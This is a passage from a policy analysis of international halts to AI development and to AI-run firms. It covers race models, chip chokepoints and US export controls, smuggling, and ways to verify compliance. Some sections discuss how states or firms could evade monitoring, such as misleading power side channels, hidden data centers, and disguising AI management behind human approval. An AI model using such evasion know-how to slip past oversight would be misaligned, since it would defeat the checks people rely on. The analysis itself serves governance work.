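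They also show why a state that understands the danger might still race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and they consider the two outcomes equally bad. They will build it. Holding back would become the safer choice only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

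*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) leaves open whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust. In its model, one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Suppose, for illustration, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Speeding up is then worth 16 on average (20% of the 80-point difference between first and second). The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm to each country from the added risk is below 16, and a problem of trust if it is above 16.

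In their basic model, Abraham and colleagues assume that two hurried projects are no more dangerous than one, so p₁ and p₂ are effectively equal. Joining the race then adds no risk, so halting is never the best reply to a rival that speeds up. They acknowledge that this result could change if a second racer increased the danger.

The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a simple estimate of how likely a catastrophe must be before a state would keep a halt that its rival was keeping. The probability must exceed 50% if the catastrophe would be as bad as winning is good, 10% if it would be 9 times as bad, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. These thresholds don't depend on how bad losing the race would be. The prospect of losing gives a state a reason to distrust its rival, but no reason to break a halt that the rival is keeping.

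A commenter on the post objected that a leader might value winning far more than the model assumes, because superintelligence could let them avoid ageing and live for a very long time. The model treats a state as a single player, but its leader might accept risks that most citizens would refuse.

### When one state is ahead

A leading state and its rival may need different reasons to stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, compare the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence with the value of winning safely. They assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply:

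- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both behave the same way. The leader will pause, regardless of what its rival does, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower will keep racing until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between those two ratios, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing, as American opponents of a unilateral halt fear China would.

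A paused state in this model can still win, though more slowly and safely, so the results may understate how hard a complete halt would be. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They argue that a joint moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Polls and summits are reasonable evidence of rising concern, but they don't show that any government thinks the danger outweighs the prize.

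*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger grows as the best AI gets further ahead of what researchers know how to make safe. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, they may either race or slow down together, and if it is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

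In the model's cooperative outcome, the leader pauses until its rival catches up, and both then advance only as fast as safety research does. The leader pauses only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise the wait would be so long and risky that the leader prefers to keep racing. Amodei's plan is nearly the reverse of the cooperative outcome, since he wants America to keep its lead while it slows down.

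### Meeting the same rival every year

An operating halt could be easier to sustain than a halt to a race to superintelligence, because that race might end with a single winner, while competition between companies continues indefinitely. If a country broke the agreement this year, its rivals could let AI run their own companies next year, and the fear of that might deter the country from breaking it.

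Suppose the states play the prisoner's dilemma with risks of 5% and 8% every year. A state that breaks the halt gains 20 in the first year, then loses 6 in every later year because its rival abandons the halt too. Keeping the halt is better if the state values next year's payoff at least 77% as much as this year's. If the rival needs an extra year to notice, the state that breaks the halt gains 20 in each of the first two years, and the threshold rises to 88%. A government facing an election might well value next year's payoff less than this.

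Fudenberg and Koh find much the same about hidden progress. The longer a company can conceal its most capable models, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and at moderate levels of danger a long enough delay makes cooperation impossible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information increases the danger, because teams cannot react to each other over time and learning who is close behind only gives them a reason to hurry. When competitors can respond, seeing what a rival is doing helps each of them hold back.

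Repeating the game does not always make cooperation more likely, however. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, each country ends up sabotaging the other. Adding repeated rounds, powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

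### Slow and disputed harm

Most of these models concern a sudden catastrophe, but the harm in Critch's production web builds up slowly, and governments tend to give distant harm less weight. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues similarly that, for AI in general, defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while losing control of AI is a future one. In its model, a state's utility is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down alone always loses.

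In the two-state model, states have much less reason to halt if the catastrophe is far off. Suppose it would come in ten years and governments discount the future by 10% a year. A loss of 200 then counts as only 77 today. At a risk of 20%, the expected loss is about 15, less than the gain of 30 from continuing. With this discounting, both the example that depended on trust and the one in which halting was always best become prisoner's dilemmas.

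Disagreement about the harm can have the same effect. If half the government's advisers think the risk is 20% and half think it is zero, officials might settle on 10% and let the companies keep running. AI-run companies would also enrich their owners and please their customers, giving both groups strong reason to dispute the evidence.

Rival countries can face a prisoner's dilemma even when AI-run companies damage only the country where they operate. Suppose that damage is 16. A country then scores 14 if it alone lets the companies continue (30 − 16), and −6 if its rival does too. If it halts while the rival continues, it still loses 20 in trade and power. If the damage were more than 30, each country would halt for its own sake and no agreement would be necessary.

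The hopeful results about superintelligence therefore apply less well to an operating halt. Katzke and Futerman similarly think controls on AI in general are unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and both will spread widely through society. They think controls on superintelligence are more promising because no economy depends on it yet. AI-run companies, by contrast, would be part of the economy from the start.

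### Misjudging the danger

If continuing alone gains a state 30 and a catastrophe would lose it 200, the state will break a halt its rival is keeping if it thinks the risk of continuing alone is below 15%. Suppose the true risk is 20% if one state continues and 25% if both do, but one government believes these figures are 10% and 12%. That government will continue whatever its rival does. The other government understands the danger, but it expects −60 from halting alone and −40 from continuing, so it continues too, and the halt fails because one government underestimated the risk.

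Exaggerated fear can have the opposite effect. If the true risks were 5% and 8% but both governments believed they were 20% and 25%, they could keep a halt and score 0 instead of −6. If only one government exaggerated the danger, its state might halt alone and lose 30.

People may not respond to the size of a risk as neatly as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where they repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved the player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but raised their chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

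In one experiment, participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%. The other player's behaviour mattered more than the level of risk. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more often when they were behind. Those findings came from an unplanned analysis, so they need confirmation. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, unlike a catastrophe that would hit both sides. Still, the experiment suggests that evidence of danger might not be enough to stop a government that believes it is losing.

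### A small hold-out

A small country has even less reason to join a halt, because its decision hardly changes the total danger. Suppose its AI-run companies would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would again cause a loss of 200, measured against the country's own economy, the added risk is an expected loss of 2. The country will keep the companies running if it expects to gain more than 2, which seems easy if other countries are expelling companies that need somewhere to go.

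Large states can often tolerate such a hold-out. If it costs each of them 0.2 in lost trade and adds the same 1% risk, each scores about −2.2 while it keeps halting. At risks of 20% and 25%, a large state that abandoned the halt would score about −10 if the other large state stayed in, and about −40 if both resumed. A halt therefore doesn't always have to include every state, at least while the hold-out stays small.

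How long a state that refuses to join stays small depends on how fast its economy grows. An economy one hundredth the size of its rival would catch up in 19 years if it grew 30% a year and the rival grew 2%. At 10% a year, it would take 61 years. The state could grow much faster at first by taking in companies from abroad, but only if it had the electricity and compute to run them.

A development halt can tolerate fewer hold-outs if MIRI's researchers are right that superintelligence built once, anywhere, could be fatal. The danger from a hold-out then depends on whether it could build superintelligence, and the size of its economy is only a rough guide to that. Roussel and colleagues also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain if more states are capable of building superintelligence.

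The small country could also gain more as other countries join the halt, much as the last tax haven to stay open can charge the highest fees. Each new member would give it more reason to stay out, unless the others penalised it.

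## How far control of AI chips limits relocation and refusal

A country that refused to join a halt would gain little from taking in AI-run firms if it had no chips to run them on, and it would struggle to build stronger AI. A few companies, nearly all in the United States or countries friendly to it, make the most advanced AI chips, so their governments could in principle cut off a hold-out's supply. The United States has tried something like this with China since 2022, and that attempt is the best evidence of how well the method works.

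### From lithography machines to finished chips

An AI chip passes through four main steps, and each is a chokepoint, meaning that so few suppliers control it that they or their governments can cut off everyone else:

1. The Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. They use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and no other company makes them.
2. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make the processors. It fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).
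3. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.
4. TSMC and a few other companies join the processor and memory into one package, nearly always in Taiwan.

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. American and Japanese companies also make many of the other tools that chip factories need.

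Tarun Chhabra, who runs Anthropic's national security work, told a US Senate subcommittee that China cannot legally buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, therefore prints fine circuits by making repeated passes with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

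### Governments that could cut off a hold-out

The United States and Taiwan could together stop most finished AI chips from reaching a country that refused to join a halt. To keep that country from making its own, they would also need the help of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply the machines, tools and memory. These five governments could therefore cut off nearly any other country.

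Washington can put a lot of pressure on the other four. It claims the right, under the foreign direct product rule, to require licenses for chips made abroad with American technology. It can also threaten a chipmaker's access to American equipment and software, which is one reason Redwood Research doubted that an AI developer could leave the United States and buy new chips elsewhere.

Having a company or factory on its soil does not automatically give a government this kind of power. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) examines the positions that 47 countries and territories hold in the AI supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, including chip assembly and testing, but its own companies hold only one position. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's nationality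 nor an activity's location establishes government control. In a country with a foreign-owned testing plant, the plant's owner or the owner's government might decide where the chips go.

The five governments would have little trouble cutting off Kazakhstan or the Marshall Islands. They would be much less effective if the United States itself were the hold-out. The other four could in theory refuse to supply it, but all of them depend on American military protection, and their factories mostly make American designs.

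A large country that refuses to join a halt can also retaliate. After the United States tightened its restrictions in 2025, China stopped shipping it rare earth minerals and magnets. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart the shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Governments that used chips to enforce a halt would have to be ready for similar losses.

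### Where the world's compute is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News (蕃新聞). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

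Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it outside the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in supercomputing, had marginal shares of the world's AI clusters in Epoch AI's data for May 2025.

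A developer that left the United States to train frontier models would therefore have very few places to go, though an AI-run firm that needed only a few chips would have many more.

### American controls since 2022

The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China. In 2019 it also restricted exports to Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips. The Biden administration went much further in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

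In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere and controlled the weights of some AI models. Industry and several allies protested. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on chips for China has changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits. Washington restricted it in April 2025 but allowed sales again in July. Chinese regulators then banned companies from buying it, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress. In December Trump approved sales of the much faster H200. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, calls it the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review such sales case by case instead of presumptively refusing them,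 according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

China's shortage of American chips is now partly its own government's choice. The January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), but Beijing again limited imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

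### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips they were not allowed to buy, because American law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in data centers in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Anthropic.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centers that already supply such compute must get a license within 90 days or risk losing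 future chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data center or a linked group. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for compute, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, which is far too few to train a frontier model but enough to run many companies.

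The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that report their shipments are exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip rules. A group of states enforcing a halt could make similar threats against countries that host AI-run companies.

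The rule applies based on a company's ultimate parent, so a Chinese company cannot escape it by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also distinguishes between uses of the same chip, because it exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media use. A government could try to write a similar rule against hosting AI-run firms, but data centers, like banks and customs officials, would have trouble identifying such firms.

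The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Anthropic reports that leading Chinese labs say a shortage of compute is a chief constraint on their models and blame export controls for it. It quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that a supply of restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact. The labs and the executive want to buy more chips, and Anthropic wants tighter controls, so both sides have reasons to emphasise the shortage. Chhabra cites a 2025 speech in which President Xi conceded more generally that China lacked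 "key core technologies" in AI.

The United States has acquired about seven times as much compute as China since 2022, but Anthropic puts the American lead in models at "several months" or more. If Anthropic is right that smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation have kept Chinese labs close, chip controls would have a larger effect without these workarounds. One study Anthropic cites estimates that stricter rules on access would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

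Some of the compute gap would probably exist without any controls. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they could not have afforded as many chips even in an open market. Four years of controls aimed mainly at China have slowed its developers but not stopped them, though nobody can say precisely how much slower they have been.

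### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total AI compute and about 3% of the world's. xAI, a leading American developer, had roughly the same amount at the time.

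Indictments and news investigations account for almost 300,000 of these H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The larger figure depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI estimated this separately from chips that disappeared from legal supply chains and from sales in China's grey market, with medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Both estimates could be wrong in the same direction because they rely on what journalists and prosecutors found.

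Trade records give some independent evidence that chips are smuggled to China through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that smuggling could explain the difference.

In the terms used for carbon rules, this is moderate leakage. It shows that a determined buyer can get many chips despite the world's strictest controls, although it would need far more to keep up with the leading developers. A small hold-out with few chips of its own might benefit greatly from much less smuggling.

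### Chips already delivered

Export controls can stop new shipments, but the chips a country already has will keep working for years. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a rough idea of how quickly chips fail. In 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about half of them traced to faulty chips or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a different chip, Meta would have lost about 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or nearly 9% a year. The true loss was probably lower, because a restart or repair can often get a chip working again.

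Suppose a hold-out has 100 units of compute when other countries cut it off, and loses 9% of what remains each year. It has 91 units after one year, 83 after two and 62 after five. Its compute takes more than seven years to fall by half.

The hold-out loses far more computing power from the chips it can no longer buy than from chip failures. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the hold-out's purchases had been growing at that rate, it would have bought 60 of its 100 units in the past year. Without the cut-off, it would have bought another 150 in the next year and 375 in the year after. Allowing for failures, it would then have had about 590 units after two years, about seven times the 83 it has under the cut-off.

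A chip cut-off would therefore help much more to stop AI development than to stop existing AI-run firms from operating. A hold-out with 83 units could not match training runs that needed hundreds, but any AI-run firms it already hosted could keep operating almost as before.

The November rule is meant to cover chips even after delivery. If a data center starts supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, it needs a license even for chips it bought years ago. But the main threat behind the rule is the loss of future chips, which works best on a company that still expects to buy some. Washington has also been reluctant to make existing data centers switch anything off. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let genuine operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that it did not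 define a genuine operator.

### Running a model takes few chips

Training a large model takes an enormous amount of compute, but one company needs very little to run it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training text, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it processes.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations. The finished model could process 60 trillion tokens with the same number of calculations. If the brake-parts maker's AI managers read and write a billion tokens a day, they would take more than 160 years to process that many.

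That workload would keep two or three H100s busy at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the company needs 20. The 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China could run 33,000 such companies. A single data center could run 37 of them and stay below the threshold in the November rule. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 18% of that is outside the United States and China, the rest of the world could run about 150,000 such companies.

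These numbers understate how hard it would be for the companies to get enough compute. Others already use most of those chips, so newcomers would have to outbid them. A company might also use a larger model, or thousands of agents at once. A hold-out that wanted AI to run its whole economy could face a compute shortage long before one that hosted a few hundred exporters. Still, controls strict enough to prevent a frontier training run might barely affect the parts maker.

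Chinese chips are also closer to American ones at running models than at training them. Running a model often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI calculates that, at a price of around $20,000, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT may offer about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but only about 30% as much arithmetic. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware too.

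### The falling cost of the same ability

The compute needed for a given task is also falling. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

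A hold-out under a chip embargo would get only part of that improvement. Some of it comes from newer chips, which the hold-out cannot buy, and some from companies cutting their profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate out these causes and estimated that better algorithms cut costs roughly threefold a year. The rate varies a lot between tasks. A study the paper cites found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

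Even a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would easily outweigh the loss of failing chips. After two years, each of the hold-out's 83 remaining units could do nine times as much work at the same level of ability, so together they would be worth about 750 of today's units. The hold-out would have fewer chips but could run seven times as many AI managers as when the embargo began.

Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it, because researchers need a lot of compute to discover them. This argument is a good reason to expect the country with the most chips to stay ahead. It matters less for a hold-out country that only wants to keep AI-run companies operating, because that country can copy improvements that researchers elsewhere publish.

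A development halt would help an embargo on chips hold AI-run firms back for longer. If most of the world's AI researchers stopped looking for better algorithms, the cost of running a model would fall more slowly. An operating halt imposed while research continued would get harder to enforce every year.

### Models that are already abroad

A hold-out also needs a model, which it can download. In 2025 the best open-weight models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most capable models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Millions of ordinary computers contain such cards, and no government could seize them all.

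American law now has no export controls specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule had created an export category for the weights of some advanced models, but the November rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. Reviving the category might help keep unpublished models in the country, but not published ones.

The supply of strong open-weight models may not last. Anthropic says that Chinese labs, which have released many of them, increasingly keep their best models to themselves, and that businesses have been slower to adopt open-weight models than closed ones. An AI-run firm in a hold-out country might then have to use an older model and could lose business to firms with better ones. But if most countries had ordered an operating halt, its main competitors would be companies run by people, and an older model would be good enough if it managed a factory better or more cheaply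 than people did.

### China's own chips

A country that expects to lose its chip supply has a strong reason to make its own chips. Anthropic points out that China began subsidising its chip industry years before the 2022 controls, so the controls did not create that ambition. But they do help Huawei, because Chinese labs that can't get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and its engineers learn what to fix from the labs' complaints. Epoch AI thinks this could speed up improvements in Huawei's software, which is still years behind Nvidia's.

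Huawei's output is still small. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output equals about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei depends heavily on foreign parts even for this output. Only about 240,000 of its chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Many others use memory that Chinese companies smuggled in or stockpiled before the December 2024 controls took effect, and the stockpile of more than 10 million stacks should run out this year.

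A hold-out could also prepare for a halt by stockpiling. Chinese companies anticipated the controls on memory and bought enough memory for one to two million AI chips. If states negotiated a halt in public for two years, every potential hold-out would have time to stockpile too.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay far behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply would cost over $40 billion and raise that to only about 11%. China probably won't have its own machines for the most advanced lithography before 2030.

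These comparisons matter most in a race, while whether a halt works depends more on how much compute a hold-out has in absolute terms. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but about as much as the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. China could then keep a very large number of AI-run firms operating without importing chips. It could probably also train models at least as strong as those that worry people today.

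A small hold-out, meaning a small country that refused to join a halt, would be in a much weaker position than China because it has no chipmaker like Huawei. It would depend on chips it had already imported, chips it could smuggle in, and chips China was willing to sell it. Chip controls could therefore limit nearly every hold-out for years if China joined the halt, but would be much less effective if China refused and began exporting its own chips.

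### Keeping a lead and enforcing a halt

The American controls exist to keep the United States ahead. Chhabra told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important thing America could control to stop China from closing the gap. In its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also says the government wants the world to adopt American AI. (The US government now calls AI in general "super intelligence".) The controls don't limit how many chips an American company may use at home or what it may do with them.

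A state that used the same controls to enforce a halt would have to restrain itself too. If the United States stopped selling chips to China but kept training its own models, it would slow China's AI development while its own, which is more advanced, continued. China would then have good reason to treat the halt as another attempt to keep it behind, and to put still more money into Huawei. The exemption for American companies in places like Malaysia would also have to end, since an American AI-run firm could otherwise escape a halt at home by running its model there.

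A domestic halt would not be technically difficult for the US government. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and five American companies own most of it, so a few orders could reach more chips than all the export controls combined. The obstacle is that the government would give up the advantage it designed those controls to protect.

A halt would also leave less room for compromise over older chips. A government that only wants a lead can sell its rival last year's chips, as Trump did with the H200, and stay ahead with this year's. Such sales would undermine an operating halt, because an H200 could run the parts maker's AI managers well in either Ohio or Shenzhen.

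## Whether a joint halt could be checked and hold-outs brought in

Chip controls can weaken a country that refuses to join a halt, but they don't show members whether the others are complying. A joint halt would also need a way to verify compliance and something to bring in countries that would rather stay out. Researchers have worked out a good deal about how to verify a halt to AI development, but much less about how to verify that people, rather than AI, are running a country's companies.

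### Finding the chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into two tasks. Inspectors check that the chips a country has declared are doing what it claims, and that it has no large undeclared collection of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add the task of following new chips from the factory, so that none of them ends up at a secret site. (A GPU is the type of processor that most AI runs on.)

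A large data center is hard to miss. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Their figures show how quickly smaller sites blend in:

| Size in H100s | Power | Can satellites pick it out? | Known data centers at least this large |
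|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, if nobody hides it | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Often not | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Electricity records have similar limits. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but Bitcoin mines and some factories also draw steady power. A 0.1-megawatt data center is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

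These limits matter because some proposed halts would cover groups of chips far too small for satellites to find. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor groups as small as 16 H100s. If each H100 averages 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the training limit in about three days and 1,000 in about a month, so countries could not enforce that limit with satellites alone.

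Epoch AI has used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few factories make them. If members tracked every new chip until it was installed at a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the halt began. If tracking failed, they could stop production. Smugglers got hundreds of thousands of chips into China despite American export controls, but those controls did not include tracking each chip to its destination.

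### Seeing what the chips do

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its chips. Chips could keep secure records of their own activity. Separate devices could intercept the data that chips exchange, or measure signals such as power use. The other three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start using these soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

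Combining several imperfect checks can make a violation much more likely to be caught. Suppose each method has a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and the methods are independent. The three that rely on people would together expose it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and all six would do so 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). The real chances are unknown. Baker and colleagues also analyzed only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their analysis does not cover small projects.

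Some technical methods for checking a halt are closer to use than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that cloud companies already record how much compute each customer uses, partly for billing. Working out what the customer did with it is harder. Inspectors can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, and as of April nobody had systematically tested whether software that classifies a chip's work still works when someone is trying to deceive it.

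Researchers have begun to test whether a chip's power use can show what it is running. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 1,610 five-second power recordings from an H200 chip, including 680 designed to mislead. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) also relies on laboratory measurements from an H200. A treaty would need methods that work across data centers with tens of thousands of chips and an uncooperative owner.

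If states don't trust the monitoring, they could switch their chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because it would end the economic benefits of running existing models. A development halt with poor verification could therefore end up close to an operating halt, even if nobody wanted one.

Research is harder to check than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods using fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small, so he puts more weight on checks that involve people. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since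 2010. A similar scheme might expose secret laboratories, at least while they still employ human researchers.

### Checking who runs a company

A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, but no such physical sign distinguishes an AI-run firm from a company that simply uses a lot of AI. The brake-parts maker's 20 H100s could be in the same data center as a hospital's, running the same model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to locate AI compute, show that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirm that safety evaluations are authentic. Inspectors could do all of this without learning whether an AI runs any of the companies using the chips.

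Scher comes closer to the problem, although his subject is banned research. He suggests that software could scan the inputs and outputs of models on monitored chips and flag anything forbidden. AI companies already scan for misuse this way, so they could add another category fairly easily. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covered everything would be much harder. Scher also considers allowing chips to run only approved models, but warns that similar locks on films and software have a poor record.

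Neither method would work well against AI management. A model that can help a manager choose a steel supplier can usually choose one itself, so a list of approved models would not separate advising from managing. The output "raise the price to $41" could be advice to a sales director or an instruction to the company's software. Records of what the model can do without permission would be more revealing, since an agent that signs purchase orders alone is doing more than advising. But the company could make the agent look like an adviser by hiring someone to press an approval button.

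Inspectors would therefore have to examine the company itself, and could use some of the methods in Scher's catalogue. American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and a government could do the same at its largest companies. American executives must personally certify their companies' financial reports and can face criminal penalties for lying. The law could also require them to certify that people make the main decisions.

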